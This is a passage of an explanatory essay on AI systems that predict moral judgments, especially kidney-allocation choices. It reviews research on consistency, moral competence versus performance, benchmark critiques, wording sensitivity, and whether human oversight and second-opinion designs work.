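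The comparison needs some care because the 17.3% comes mainly from different people disagreeing, while the models' figures come from asking one system repeatedly. A decisive person asked repeatedly would also give the same answer most of the time. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult a single system again and again, so its answers should be judged by whether they reflect the range of human opinion. That is fair if the system is supposed to represent the public, but less fair if it is supposed to act like one adviser.

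Another test avoids part of this problem by letting respondents flip a coin. People used that option across most pairs, but the language models rarely did. Rewording the option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

In *Who gets the kidney?*, a university news story about the study, Fetzer (2026) quotes Hadi Hosseini, who led it, as saying that chatbots "fixate on a single factor" where people balance several. The data support this for people as a group. But eight of the 20 Duke interviewees decided a hard case by one prominent feature, and on the same pair one person chose by years of life while another chose by waiting time. If each person fixates on a different factor, their combined answers will look balanced.

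Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, improved accuracy considerably. The researchers took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, fine-tuned four smaller language models on the first 30, and tested them on the last ten. On a choice between two patients, where guessing would get 50%, accuracy rose from 54–58% to 69–77%. With the coin-flip option included, it rose from 41–46% to 56–66%.

The trained models did start flipping coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

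The most useful result for the Duke method is in an appendix to a paper by Dickerson and colleagues. They showed eight language models 20 of a person's past decisions and asked them to predict the next 20. The models were 51% to 64% accurate, about the same as without the examples. A simple decision tree fitted to the same 20 answers was 77% accurate, and a small neural network was 82% accurate. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But for predicting one surgeon's decisions, these results favor fitting a small model to that surgeon's own answers, as the Duke team proposed in 2021.

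### Which answers to keep

In the 2025 interview paper, two years after the averaging problem was published, the Duke team and its collaborators suggested three remedies.

The first is to model people individually, with rules and thresholds that can vary. That suits a surgeon who wants a check on his own judgment, but a national waiting list needs one policy, so somebody still has to choose between Ruth and Omar.

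Another option is to add short interviews to the surveys, to record people's reasons as well as their choices. A reason can show whether a change of mind came from a new consideration or from boredom. Stated reasons are not fully reliable, though. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, the people with the most stable answers based their choices on only a few features but rated more features than those as important. Interviews also cost much more than recording choices alone.

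For decisions that affect everyone, Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses an issue and tries to agree on a policy. Feffer and colleagues also recommend deliberation over just putting disagreements through a formula. Deliberation is the best of the three answers to the averaging problem, because Ruth and Omar would have to hear each other's arguments. It also reduces the AI's role. If an assembly agrees on how to rank patients, a hospital can write the ranking down, and a model would mainly be useful for combinations the assembly never discussed.

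None of this settles which of a person's own answers should count, a question Keswani and colleagues raise but leave open. The most stable participants in their study relied more and more on their favorite feature as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case the early answers are better, or working out what they really thought, in which case the later ones are, and their choices would look the same either way.

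The team's earlier idea of an idealized judgment would exclude answers given when tired, if researchers could identify them. It would not help with a rested, well-informed surgeon who on Monday favors the patient who has waited longer and on Thursday favors the one expected to live longer. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing such people their inconsistencies. That seems right, and more honest than confidently predicting his choice. But a surgeon deciding at 3 a.m. would learn from it only that he has chosen both ways before.

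## Whether predicting moral judgments is moral reasoning

Even if the surgeon's answers never changed and a model predicted nearly all of them, someone could object that the model only reproduces his verdicts and does no moral reasoning. TechCrunch briefly made this objection in its remark about statistical machines. Philosophers have since developed it at length, mostly with chatbots in mind rather than the Duke project.

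### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. According to the university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), a system performs well if it produces morally appropriate answers and is competent if it produces them because of the morally relevant considerations. A student who memorizes the answers to an ethics exam performs well but may not know how to answer a new case.

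In 2026, May and researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published a plan in Nature to test AI models for competence. Chatbots' training data already includes the standard moral problems and the commentary on them, so the plan calls for unfamiliar problems, such as a puzzle about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. Testers would also vary both relevant and irrelevant details of each problem. For example, a competent system should judge that lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but not when the lie protects a surprise party, and its answer should not depend on whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday.

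The kidney model passes part of this test by design. The day of the week can't affect its predictions because it is not one of the model's features, and the features are facts that people said should count. But the model can still be right for the wrong reason. Suppose a surgeon cares about how many years a patient will gain, and in nearly all of his past cases the younger patient stood to gain more. The model might put most of the weight on age. Its predictions would look excellent until it had to compare a 30-year-old with a poor prognosis to a healthy 60-year-old. Researchers who use invented patients can prevent this by including many pairs in which the older patient would gain more years, but they can't add such pairs to a surgeon's real records.

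The model also can't account for anything missing from its list. If one patient had given a kidney to a stranger years earlier, many people would think that mattered, but it wouldn't change the model's prediction.

*Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar that OpenAI partly funded, reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral abilities of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 scored them against a reference answer, often from crowdworkers or experts. Only 33 asked for justifications, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None checked whether a model's justification was the real basis for its verdict. The study also found that researchers rarely test properly for "moral sensitivity", its term for the ability to pick out the relevant facts. In nearly every paper, a researcher had already reduced the situation to the facts that mattered,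 which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99% of the work for the model.

The Duke researchers do much the same when they edit the list of features and then score a model on how well it matches held-out choices. Their method gives better justifications than a chatbot, which can produce a fluent explanation that had nothing to do with its answer. The weights in a Bradley–Terry model are the whole calculation, so they explain the model's prediction. They don't necessarily explain the surgeon's choice, because the surgeon may have followed a rule that the weights only approximate.

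Snoswell and colleagues would instead hold AI to the standard that people in a diverse society apply to each other. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, has adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. A kidney model treats similar cases alike, since it always gives the same patient the same score, but the reasons for its scores are weak. If it counts a year of waiting twice as much as a year of life, the only reason available is that these weights fit the surgeon's choices.

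*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current language models lack competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. By that definition, a model that predicts moral judgments with fitted weights lacks it too. This is a strong objection to letting the model allocate kidneys alone, but a weak one to using it as a second opinion, because the surgeon can supply the concern and take the responsibility.

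### Whether there are right answers to match

A model could also copy people's reasons faithfully and still be wrong if the people were wrong. LaCroix and Luccioni go further, arguing in a 2025 article in the journal AI and Ethics that nobody can build a benchmark that measures how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark scores a system's answers to a set of test questions, and here the scoring would need morally correct answers to compare them with.

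Researchers often take their test questions from moral dilemmas, which LaCroix and Luccioni consider a misuse. In one pair of cases, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first case, a bystander can switch it to a track where it will kill one person instead. In the second, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Someone who wants to minimize deaths would act in both cases. A follower of Kant would at least refuse to push the man, because that uses him as a means. Most people say they would act only in the first case. Philosophers use these dilemmas to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions, so writing an answer key would require taking a side in those conflicts.

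LaCroix and Luccioni think such benchmarks assume moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. In their view, AI researchers are seldom entitled to assume this. They prefer to talk about values instead of ethics. Values always belong to somebody, so researchers would have to say whose values they were measuring.

LaCroix and Luccioni's conclusion seems too strong. Snoswell and colleagues also deny that most moral questions have a known correct answer, but they hold that in extreme cases some verdicts are clearly unreasonable. A test could at least count how often a system gives such verdicts. A system that allocated kidneys by race would fail, whether or not moral realism is true. LaCroix and Luccioni could reply that the test only measures agreement with widely shared values, but that agreement is still worth measuring.

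The argument mostly does not apply to a project that claims only to predict. Which patient a surgeon picked is an ordinary fact, so a model can predict his choices with 90% accuracy whatever the truth about morality. The values it reflects are also clearly his. The objection applies when somebody treats 90% accuracy as a measure of how ethical the model is, an easy mistake to make after reading a headline like the one about Delphi.

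The Duke team's idealized judgments are harder to check because nobody can observe them directly. What a surgeon would choose if he were rested, informed and unbiased is still a fact about him, so predicting it does not require moral realism either. Researchers could give him the missing information, let him rest and ask again, which would help with ignorance and fatigue but not with any bias that remained. Testing the corrected model against his actual choices would not show whether the correction worked, because accuracy should fall if the model stops copying his mistakes and would also fall if the correction failed.

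### Cases that differ by a word

A predictor is most useful in cases that nobody has judged yet, but it is also most likely to fail in those cases. Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this with 30 short moral scenarios for which earlier research had found that GPT-3.5's ratings closely matched people's. They changed the meaning of each scenario by changing a few words. For example, a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones.

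The researchers recruited 400 Americans and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original scenarios or the reworded ones, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both sets, ten times each. One of them, Centaur, was a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate people in psychology experiments. These are the results from the August 2025 version of the paper:

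| | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | | | 2.20 |

People's average rating of the prisoner campaign fell from 2.6 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 3.86 to 3.81. GPT-4o-mini also gave 3.61 to a person who "rescued a tree from an injured kitten", compared with 0.8 from people. Llama's and Centaur's ratings changed more than those of the two OpenAI models, but often for different scenarios than people's ratings did. Centaur's extra training made almost no difference.

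Some of the reworded scenarios are absurd, but the instructions warned both people and models about that, and the one about prisoners is sensible. The experiment is good evidence that models can agree almost perfectly with people on familiar scenarios and still miss what changed when those scenarios are reworded. It is much weaker evidence about AI in late 2026, because all four models tested are now old.

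A kidney model has no text to misread, but it can have a similar problem with patients unlike those in the survey. If the survey patients had between zero and four dependents, the model has to extrapolate from much smaller families to make a prediction for a patient with nine.

### How newer models do

Recent language models are better at finding the moral considerations in a case than the 2024 press commentary suggested. In *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers to moral dilemmas with philosophers' lists of points that a good answer should cover. Strong models covered only about 60% to 75% of the points. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argued that the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written checklists while the models had written essays. When they asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write checklists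 too, their checklists captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. Lazar also co-wrote *Beyond Verdicts*, so one of the field's critics now thinks that some of the criticism went too far.

The new figure also calls for some caution, because four small, older models scored 81% to 86% on the same task, and one of them, Mistral 7B, scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either almost any language model can easily list moral considerations, or the automated grading was too lenient. Zhu and Lazar also leave open whether the models reach their judgments for the right reasons.

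Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested whether irrelevant material distracts models. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short moral cases, then repeated the request with unrelated stories, pointless details or old chat logs added. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed similar. On a similarity scale where identical lists score 1, lists made with and without the added material averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases.

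This does not contradict the rewording experiment by Schröder's team, which tested whether a model's answers change when something relevant changes. Kilov and colleagues tested whether answers stay the same when nothing relevant does. GPT-4o-mini failed the rewording test because its ratings were so stable. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but does not prove it.

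The results are worse when models have to act. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine leading models in charge of simulated tasks. In one, a chemical leak is developing and the model can intervene at once or obey an instruction to wait for legal review. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario with the same facts in different words, and raised the stakes in five steps. They tested whether each model followed a consistent policy, without treating either choice as correct. No model was consistent across all three scenarios. In the most extreme case, changing only the wording shifted how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points.

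That is a maximum, not an average, and three scenarios are a small sample. Still, it would be wrong to repeat the 2024 claim that AI can't identify the nuances of a moral problem. But a model that lists the nuances well may not act on them reliably. Acting on them reliably matters more for a hospital, and a small fitted model has the advantage in this respect, although it is less capable than any of these systems.

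### A second opinion that people can ignore

The Duke researchers want their model only to warn a surgeon when his choice departs from his own standards. The model doesn't need to reason to do this, just as a smoke alarm doesn't need to understand fire to be useful. The surgeon would still make the decision, as many of the interviewees wanted.

Vincent Conitzer, who has worked with the group since before the OpenAI grant, is less confident about that last part. His paper *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (2024), published four months before TechCrunch's report, gives seven reasons for letting AI systems make decisions with a moral component. He concedes at the start that morality lacks the kind of accepted mathematical frameworks that logic, probability and strategy have. He thinks learning from human judgments may be the most promising approach for now, although those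 judgments are imperfect. He does not claim that the benefits outweigh the risks in any of his examples.

Two of his reasons apply to the surgeon at 3 a.m. Some decisions have to be fast, and people judge badly when they are tired, ill or personally involved. But Conitzer points out that human review may also be impossible in these situations. When a system has to act faster than people can, he sees no built-in limit on how bad the consequences could be. The surgeon does have a few minutes to evaluate the warning, but he needs it because he is groggy, and he is still groggy when he evaluates it.

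In kidney exchanges, a committee could choose among several sets of swaps that software proposes, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially, so the software must first select a few to show. If it ignores moral considerations when selecting them, the committee may never see the best option. If it takes them into account, it has made part of the moral decision before the committee sees any options.

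Conitzer values AI for its consistency. Auditors can test a fixed system on many inputs, and nobody can bribe it. But if people may overrule the system whenever they like, their biases can return. He suggests allowing overrides only when a supermajority of human judges agrees. That would protect the system's policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise that the doctor still decides. He warns against assuming "that we can always effectively bring humans into the loop".

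Even when a person has the final say, they might rely on the prediction instead of thinking for themselves. The Duke group tested something close to this before the OpenAI grant. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) told participants that an AI had assessed their values, but had actually assigned the assessments at random. The participants chose between two kidney patients, one with a longer life expectancy and the other with more dependents.

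In the first experiment, 91 people made ten choices, read the fake assessment and made the same choices again. The assessment had no detectable effect. In the second, 322 people saw the assessment before they chose. Those told they cared more about life expectancy favored the patient expected to live longer 56% of the time, compared with 45% for people who got no assessment. The difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Telling people they cared more about dependents had no clear effect.

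The third experiment, with 369 people, compared the supposed AI with "expert psychologists". The life-expectancy assessment raised the figure from 40% to 60% when it came from the psychologists. When it came from the AI, the figure rose only to 45%, an increase that could have been due to chance.

These results don't support a general fear that people obey whatever a computer tells them, but they are only a rough guide to the surgeon's situation. The participants were online workers, the assessments described their values instead of recommending a patient, and people in 2020 had much less experience taking advice from AI. An accurate prediction based on hundreds of a surgeon's decisions might be more persuasive than a random assessment. Chan and colleagues expected that genuine assessments could have a stronger effect.

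The difference between the first two experiments suggests that a hospital could, as a precaution, require the surgeon to record his own choice before he sees the prediction. People who had already made their choices did not change their minds, perhaps because they had settled on a rule, although the comparisons in that experiment were also simpler. The requirement fits the Duke proposal, in which the prediction checks a judgment the surgeon has already made.

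It would also protect the model. If the surgeon sees the prediction before deciding and tends to follow it, his later choices will partly reflect the model's influence. A model retrained on those choices would seem to predict him increasingly well, even if he had stopped thinking about the patients.
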